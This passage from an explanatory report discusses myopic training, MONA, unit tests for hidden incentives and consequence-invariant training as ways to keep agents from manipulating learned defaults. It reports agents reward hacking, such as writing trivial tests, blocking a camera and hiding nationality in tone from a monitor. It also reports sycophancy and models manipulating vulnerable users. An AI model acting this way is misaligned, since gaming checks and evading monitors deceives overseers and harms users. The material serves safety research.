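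Treutlein and Hudson prefer oracles with stop-gradients partly because such an oracle's reports match its beliefs, and partly because training doesn't favor fixed points with higher scores. If there are several fixed points, which one the oracle reaches depends on the starting point and the details of training. The oracle may still influence outcomes while finding a fixed point, so Treutlein and Hudson consider it safest to have an oracle predict only what it can't influence. This is an argument for freezing defaults or learning them from held-out episodes.

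A learner can also act as if it had a stop-gradient without an explicit one. If it trains only on historical data, its predictions can't have affected the outcomes, so training never rewards it for influencing them. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a system might learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to influence outcomes. They don't claim that training guarantees this, since a model may pursue a different objective on new questions. They also warn that a search that selects learning algorithms by accumulated score would favour ones that ignore the stop-gradient.

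### A default that confirms itself

A default can settle at a bad fixed point even when nothing rewards the agent for moving it there. Suppose an agent does routine work every week, worth 3 if careful and 1 if sloppy. Its objective subtracts 4 times the probability that the default would have done the other kind of work. At the end of each week, a learning rule sets the default to the mix of careful and sloppy work in the log. Training optimizes each week's work with the default held constant.

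| Share of sloppy work in the default | Score for careful work | Score for sloppy work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

If the default starts out careful, it stays careful. But suppose a faulty machine spoils four-fifths of one week's work, and the log records that work as sloppy. The agent now scores 0.2 for sloppy work and −0.2 for careful work, so it works sloppily all the next week. From then on the default is entirely sloppy. Even if an engineer repairs the machine, the agent will keep scoring 1 a week instead of 3.

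A reviewer looking for baseline manipulation would find none here, because the agent never gained from lowering its default. But blocking the credit for lowering a default also blocks the credit for restoring it. One week of careful work would lower the agent's score that week by 2, from 1 to −1, and then add 2 to its score in every later week. Training that treats the default as a constant can't connect the later gains with the initial loss.

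The trap depends on the strength of the penalty. Let c be the penalty's coefficient, which is 4 in the table. Sloppy work scores higher once its share in the default exceeds

$$\frac{2+c}{2c}.$$

If c is no more than 2, the difference in value between careful and sloppy work, this threshold is at least 100%, so a bad default can't sustain itself. A designer could do this calculation before training, or simulate a spoiled week and see whether the default recovers.

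### Putting foresight back

The myopic agent that neglects its tools shows why few people want purely myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues try to solve this problem in their 2025 paper on MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training still looks only at the current step, but an overseer adds a judgement about the future:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right].$$

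Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. If the overseer recognises that maintenance will be worth 2 next period, the agent gets −1 + 2 = +1 for it and learns to maintain its tools.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a strategy the designer would not want earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are needed together but are not enough alone. Baseline manipulation fits this description because sloppy work alone only loses 2, and x alone fails the filter.

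Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval, but not over later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them. Next period's default is a later state, so the MONA agent has no incentive to influence it. It may still try to mislead the overseer within the current step.

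For a learned default, the guarantee therefore depends on how the overseer estimates the future. If the overseer simulates period 2 under model A, with the filter in place, the approval is 9 for sloppy work and 3 for careful work. Adding the immediate payoffs gives 10 and 6, so training favours sloppy work again. If the overseer instead judges the future by what careful work would be worth next period, and gives no credit for getting x past the filter, the totals are 4 for sloppy work and 6 for careful work, so training favours careful work.

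### The experiments on MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the final reward.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's reward depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the Gemini model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn.

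After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote functions that returned a constant. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on independent tests that neither agent saw, and this held on average over ten runs of each method.

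The second setting was the loan task described earlier, which was designed so that an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 in reward for its decisions. The MONA agent averaged about that much. The ordinary agent exceeded it, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality. Like the model with the frozen decision-maker, it had learned to convey nationality through its tone, and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality detected almost nothing.

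The monitor turned out not to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so tone was easier for it to learn.

Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and collect two rewards. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer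 horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed strongly at some horizon without blocking the camera.

In the released data that Heath (2026) analysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a neural network agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

An agent might avoid cheating only because it never tries to cheat. In early versions of the coding task, both methods produced honest agents for that reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore started one Camera Dropbox agent from a policy that always cheated. MONA trained the cheating out of it about as quickly as it taught the task from scratch. This result is stronger evidence than the others that MONA changes what training rewards, not just what the agent explores.

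A fourth setting was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, for instance by hinting at their limits in comments, but they settled on competitive bidding with both ordinary training and MONA.

### The cost, and whose foresight it is

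MONA usually lowers the total measured reward an agent gets, because the agent doesn't maximize that total. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first mistook it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA therefore steers the agent away from good plans that nobody understands, as well as bad ones.

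In theory, the loss can be zero, because the MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the true future value of acting optimally. If the approval equals the future value of following some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. In practice, an overseer knows neither value. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised more monitoring first. They expected MONA to matter when overseers could no longer rely on detecting bad behaviour.

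How the overseer forms an approval matters as much as how accurate the approval is. In the safest version, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes the outcome and credits the earlier steps accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker falls between these extremes.

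Asking a better forecaster isn't safe either. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hint about nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hint without understanding it. *MONA three month later* rules out highly accurate simulators for the same reason. The overseer should approve a strategy only if a trusted person can understand how it succeeds.

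Heath tested using a learned model to supply the approval. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the difference was the agent's reward. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Most configurations also had only one run, and the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath accepts that longer training might bring back either the ability or the cheating.

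The designer also has to choose the horizon. Extending it to several steps recovers some of the agent's ability. With a learned default, this is safe only if the agent can't change the default through its work and benefit from the change within the horizon. A horizon of a day looks reasonable if the default updates once a month, but it would have to be very short if the default updates every few minutes.

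Even a perfectly optimized myopic agent can carry out a multi-step hack by chance if the first step happens to earn reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent earns 91 by looking one step ahead and −91 by looking two steps ahead, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. They think a myopic agent is unlikely to find real long-term hacks by luck, but say they can't prove it.

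### The dispute over myopia

The strongest claim for myopic agents concerns almost exactly the problem of a learned default. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, considers an agent that imitates a person and gives the future no weight. Such an agent never imitates badly now to make its later imitation easier. The post adds that any imperfection in the imitation would still be unsafe.

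Advocates also argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. If a reward function slightly overvalues something, training can find an extreme plan that exploits the error, because it reinforces every step that leads to the payoff. With approval, the overseer would have to approve each step, and most people would object long before the plan was finished. Much of today's training already works this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically rate single responses, and *MONA three month later* describes this as myopic optimization of human approval.

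Richard Ngo made the opposing case in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues cite as questioning the approach's value. One difficulty is that under myopic training the overseer, rather than the agent, has to work out which actions lead to good results. With ordinary training, the overseer can leave tool maintenance unscored and wait to see whether the next period goes well, but with myopic training the overseer has to know in advance whether the maintenance will help.

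If the overseer waits before giving approval, the incentive may come back. Suppose a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final state is excellent. An overseer who looks back over the whole series will approve of every action in it, and training will reinforce them all. The overseer is then assigning credit to the earlier steps in place of the agent.

Defenders reply that the overseer doesn't need to see the outcome because the overseer can be more capable than the agent, for instance by consulting other AI systems or having two of them debate each proposal. This depends on people being able to judge an action without estimating its consequences. If they can't, approval mostly reproduces a long-run reward, including its errors. Defaults seem to demand less of the overseer. To reject sloppy work, a person needs to know what good routine work looks like but doesn't need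 to foresee project x.

The other objection, which many defenders of myopic training accept, is that training with a short horizon needn't produce a model that cares only about the short term. Training adjusts a model according to its immediate scores, so it treats a model that scores well to further a distant goal the same as one with no such goal. Farquhar and colleagues concede that if developers instil a "character" in a model, the model may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

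An overseer who rewards foresight may make an agent more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals has this effect, including when the training uses short episodes meant to produce long-term optimization. MONA seems to train agents this way whenever the overseer approves actions for their distant benefits, although the MONA experiments did not test whether agents developed goals beyond the episode.

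In the running example, myopic training would still discourage sloppy work in a model with a long-term interest in x being carried out, because sloppy work lowers its immediate score by 2. That protection is only as strong as the difference in score. If the model finds a kind of sloppy work that the scorer can't distinguish from careful work, both earn 3 in period 1 and the difference is zero. A purely myopic model would then have no preference between them, but a model with even a slight long-term interest in x would choose the sloppy work, and nothing in its training would correct it.

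## Testing whether the incentive is gone or only hidden

A myopic agent that works carefully produces the same logs whether it has nothing to gain from a worse default or could gain but has never learned this. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to change the training process and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The most revealing change is to add outer loops, which are processes that select or tune whole learners by their results. Engineers use them routinely, for instance when they save several versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best.

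### A test in miniature

The running example works as a small test. Suppose an engineer has two checkpoints (saved versions) of a myopically trained agent, one of which happens to be sloppy. The sloppy checkpoint earns 10 over both periods when scored by model A, and the careful one earns 6. The engineer therefore keeps the sloppy one, even though every training update favoured careful work. Scoring the checkpoints on a single period doesn't necessarily help. In period 2 alone, the sloppy checkpoint earns 9 and the careful one 3, because each starts that period with the default its own earlier work produced.

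For a real system, the procedure is:

1. Build a tiny environment in which lowering the default costs a little now and pays more later.
2. Train the system there with the method, reward and update schedule planned for the real one.
3. Add every outer loop that will surround the real system, including the tuning of learning rates, the choice among checkpoints and the choice among whole training runs.
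4. Count how often the agent lowers its default, over many random seeds.
5. Repeat the test with the default frozen, to see how often the same behaviour occurs by accident, and with a learner trained on the two-period total, to check that the test can detect the behaviour at all.

A learner might pass only because it never tries sloppy work, so the reviewer can also start some copies of it with a sloppy policy, as in the MONA experiments.

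Engineers should use the results to judge the training procedure, not to choose checkpoints. Rerunning training until a checkpoint passes adds another outer loop that selects for passing the test.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues describe their "unit tests" as the first published method for checking whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals an incentive. They kept the test environments extremely simple so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

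In the supervised learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step, which makes it trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next one. If that variance is 1, the reduction is about four times the increase. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

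Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the present step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers train the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect, and they count cooperation as a failure. Cooperation corresponds to sloppy work in the running example, since in both the agent accepts less reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

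Krueger and colleagues also varied how much immediate reward an agent gives up by cooperating. If it gives up nothing, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer either action, so if it consistently favors cooperation, something else in the training process must be the cause. A reviewer of a learned default could run the same test by making sloppy work as valuable as careful work in period 1. The reviewer could also remove the gain from a lower default by making project x worth 4 under model B, so that it passes whatever the default is. If the agent is just as sloppy then, that gain isn't the reason.

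### Results with and without an outer loop

The plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed. PBT did not change the reward at each step, and each learner still trained only on its present reward or error.

PBT is an unusually powerful outer loop. Many tuning methods adjust only settings such as the learning rate, but PBT also copies the learners' parameters many times in one run, so it can spread a learned behavior directly.

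Failures were more common with short intervals between rounds of copying, because the outer loop acted more often. They were also more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an outlier that does unusually well by being non-myopic. Selection by two-period score needs only one sloppy copy. As a rough calculation, if one trained copy in 1,000 is sloppy by accident, the chance that a population contains at least one is 1% with 10 copies, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

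The agents still failed when PBT acted after every step and looked only at the latest reward, even though one might expect PBT to be harmless under those conditions. Krueger and colleagues think PBT also exploits a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too and is therefore in a better situation.

They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2, and PBT replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2, because it now faces the result of its own defection. One step later both defectors earn −1/2, less than the cooperators, and PBT starts to replace them.

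To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues tested each in an algorithm that lacked the other. When they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and this persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The cause resembles the confounding that kept the uncorrected Q-learner tampering in the work on decoupled approval. After a stretch of defection, the rewards the agent has seen for defecting are mostly −1/2, while those it has seen for cooperating come mostly from stretches in which cooperation earned 0.

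The Q-learning failures happened only from a contrived start, with a cooperative first state and a planted memory of defection going badly. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the failures show why one or two training runs aren't enough for a test. If a third of runs fail, five runs will all pass about 13% of the time.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If a learner accepts a loss to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training (PBT) compares learners with one another, so the learner that accepted the loss does worse in the comparison both because its own score falls and because a rival's rises.

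In the running example, suppose a sloppy copy and a careful copy exchange workshops after period 1, and each workshop keeps its default. The sloppy copy earns 1, then moves to a workshop with a careful default, where x fails, so it earns 3 in period 2. The careful copy earns 3, then moves to a workshop with a sloppy default and earns 9 from x. The totals are 4 for the sloppy copy and 12 for the careful one, so selection now favours careful work. These totals match the two middle rows of the two-copies table in the discussion of control incentives, which an agent that keeps its own default could never reach.

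Context swapping reduced the failure rate in both unit tests almost to that of the plain learners. With swapping, there was also no run in which Q-learning cooperated most of the time. The main exception was PBT with only 10 learners and copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

For a learned default, the method depends on where the default is stored. If the default is a copy of the agent's own parameters, it moves with the agent, so swapping workshops has no effect. If all copies share a single default learned from pooled logs, swapping is unnecessary within the group, because a sloppy copy takes the loss of 2 alone while every copy shares the benefit. But an engineer who compares whole training runs, each with its own pooled default, would again favour the run whose default has fallen.

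### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of a user's page and tries to predict which type the user will choose. Showing an article makes the user more interested in that topic, and makes that type of user more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by making its users' tastes more predictable or by driving away users it predicts badly.

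One experiment compared 20 recommenders trained normally with 20 that used population-based training (PBT), which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps and did not tune any settings. This is essentially repeated checkpoint selection. Over 20 trials, PBT raised accuracy faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

A recommender might cause more change simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, PBT caused less change than normal training, and above 60% it caused more. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive, so a test on a weak prototype can miss behaviour that appears in the finished system.

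Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. It had little effect on the changes in the audience when combined with PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. In the unit tests, the best action is the same in every copy of the environment. In the news simulation, each copy's audience develops differently, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience is moved to another with different tastes.

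Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as the delicate part of the environment and loyalty to the service as something a recommender may legitimately earn. To apply path-specific objectives to the outer loop, they changed the score PBT used to decide which recommenders to copy. In the simplest version, PBT scored each recommender as though users still had their original interests. In the running example, the same method would score both checkpoints against the original careful default. The sloppy checkpoint would then total 4 and the careful one 6, so the engineer would keep the careful one.

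All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. They had little effect on accuracy or on changes in loyalty, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. But it later improved accuracy, and by the end, users' interests had drifted further than without it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that context swapping eventually returns each learner to an environment it has already influenced, so it weakens the incentive without removing it.

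### Removing the motive is not enough

Even random recommendations caused some drift in users' interests, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. No change to the recommender's incentives can prevent that.

Farquhar and colleagues draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. Requiring a user to type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while requiring a secret password helps against both. Removing an agent's motive protects a default that is safe but not secure. For example, a rule that ignores isolated records when learning the default would probably withstand an occasional bad record, but an agent with a motive could supply as many bad records as it needed to change the default. If a single bad record can change the default, removing the motive leaves the main danger in place.

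The useful behaviour may also cause the harm. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting articles are also radicalising. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's views would still radicalise them by recommending those articles. Similarly, an agent that becomes faster at its projects may leave shorter, less informative records of routine work, and so lower its default without gaining from the change.

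A designer therefore needs to monitor the default even after removing the incentive. They should compare it with a fixed copy saved before the agent started, because comparing each version with the previous one misses slow change. Suppose the default is worth 3 and loses 0.05 every week, and the alarm sounds at a change of more than 0.1. A week-on-week comparison never triggers the alarm, and project x passes the filter in week 21, whereas a comparison with the saved copy triggers it in week 3. The copy is used only for measurement, so the agent's actual default doesn't become outdated when the copy does.

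Krueger and colleagues measured audience drift as the KL divergence between the current and initial mix of users, and interest drift as the angle between the current and initial lists of interests. A designer could similarly measure a default's KL divergence from its saved copy over a fixed list of situations. If the default is a filter, the designer should also resubmit previously rejected proposals, since a small change to the filter may let some through.

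The designer also needs a control to interpret the drift. The simplest is to run the same default-learning rule on records from human staff, or from an agent that acts at random, and see how far the default moves. If it moves just as far, the rule probably needs repair, and another change to the agent's training won't help much.

### Barring feedback from deployment

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a much stricter standard, consequence-invariant training, for a system that only predicts. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and separate code uses the estimates according to explicit, audited rules. Nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers.

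The rule covers the choice of checkpoints as well as the training updates. Engineers may compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset, but not by their error after deployment. Comparing them by error after deployment can select for influence, even though it looks like ordinary quality control. In the earlier bank example, the exaggerating oracle has a lower error after deployment than the honest one, so an engineer who compared them this way would keep the exaggerating oracle.

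The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to arrange this. Training first fits beliefs about the past to the data, then uses those beliefs to make forecasts. A stop-gradient between the two steps prevents forecast errors from altering the beliefs. The researchers haven't yet shown that this method meets their formal condition.

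The formal condition is a symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Write σQ for the relabelled version of a predictor Q, and P(Q → Q′) for the probability that one training update turns Q into Q′. Training is consequence-invariant only if

$$P(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = P(Q \to Q').$$

Training has to treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. An objective that favoured one of two equally likely futures would break this symmetry, because it would favour the other after relabelling.

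Bengio and colleagues apply the same symmetry to a finished predictor in an example with a counter that moves left or right along a line. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to position 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the counter rightwards at position 3 must pull it leftwards equally strongly at −3. This prevents it from steering the counter to 5 from every starting point. It can still steer the counter to 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place, so the protection depends on which symmetries are available.

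Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C limits how much training can raise that fraction. Choosing among trained copies by their results in deployment can make C large. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 copies, it raised the chance of ending up with a sloppy copy from one in 1,000 to 63%, an increase of more than 600 times. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should both be small without such selection, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also accept that consequence-invariance is hard to test from behaviour alone. A reviewer would have to inspect the training code and ask the engineers how they choose which copies to keep.

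An agent trained on the payoffs of its projects can't meet this standard, because those payoffs are consequences of its actions. The model that learns the default could meet it more easily, since it predicts how trusted staff would do the routine. The designer could train that model on a fixed set of records, without choosing between versions by how much the agent earned with them.

Commercial developers often select models by how they perform with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes trials in which a small number of users receive a candidate model, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 after positive results, but the model proved excessively agreeable. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company withdrew it after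 three days. Neither its usual evaluations nor the user trials had detected the problem, although some experts had expressed concerns. The case shows that an outer loop driven by user feedback can select a model that has learned to please users in an unwanted way. How much the selection contributed is unclear, because training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward.

### When the next run learns from the last

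Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers one training run on one fixed dataset. They allow engineers to record the effects of deployment and add them to a larger dataset for a later run. The current run gives the predictor no reason to influence that later dataset, but it may do so anyway. Bengio and colleagues assume nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and they do not analyze attacks of that kind.

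If people choose which outputs enter the next dataset, their choices can act as an outer loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies image generators that are repeatedly trained on the outputs of their own that users pick. It proves that this process maximises the expected value of the reward that describes the users' choices, even though each training run only imitates its dataset.

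A small calculation shows what this could do to a default. Suppose that 1% of the routine work in the first dataset is sloppy. The model produces two versions of each job, and a manager keeps one for the next dataset. If one version is sloppy and the other careful, the manager keeps the sloppy one three times out of four, perhaps because it arrives sooner. If p is the sloppy share in one dataset, the share in the next is

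$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = 1.5\,p - 0.5\,p^2.$$

The share rises to 1.5%, then 2.2%, then 3.3%, and exceeds 50% in the eleventh round. At that point the average default is worth less than 2, and project x passes. No run rewarded the model for sloppy work or for getting x approved. If the manager had picked at random, the share would have stayed at 1% on average.

Adding fresh human records helps, but it may take a lot of them. If careful human work makes up 10% of every dataset in this example, the sloppy share still rises to about 78%. Human work has to make up a third of the data before the sloppy share falls towards zero. In experiments on small labelled photographs, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) likewise found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when attackers manipulated some of the users' choices.

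These calculations treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which the outputs also change what users like, and therefore what they keep and what the next model learns. A manager who sees sloppy work every day may start keeping it more than three times out of four.

Labelling the source of each record would preserve more of the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues already require the dataset to distinguish direct observations from claims, with the source and date of each claim. A default-learning rule could use similar labels to exclude the agent's own work. The labels wouldn't identify staff who had picked up the agent's habits, so the designer would still need the saved copy to detect drift.

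### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published a unit test for baseline manipulation in a language model. The closest work tests whether models learn to manipulate the people who give them feedback, which may also be used to train the reference policy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on simulated user feedback can learn manipulation and deception that go well beyond flattery. Even if only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

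A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss such a model. With 50 conversations, the chance of seeing no vulnerable user is about 36%, and it takes about 150 to bring that below 5%. A test for baseline manipulation has the same problem if the agent is sloppy only in the few situations that affect its default. The reviewer should therefore find out which records the default-learning rule relies on most and separately test the agent in the situations that produce them.

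The researchers also tried further safety training and used other language models to filter the training data. Both had limited effect and sometimes led the model to subtler harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable check, because training distorted it towards justifying whatever had earned a high reward.

Language models also make a passed test harder to interpret. A small network in the prisoner's dilemma starts with no knowledge of the situation, so its behaviour comes almost entirely from the training under test. A language model already has habits from earlier training, and may recognise the toy environment as a test. Reviewers should run the test before and after the new training and compare the results. If the model was already careful before the new training, a pass afterwards is little evidence that this training hides the incentive, and no evidence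 that the incentive is absent.
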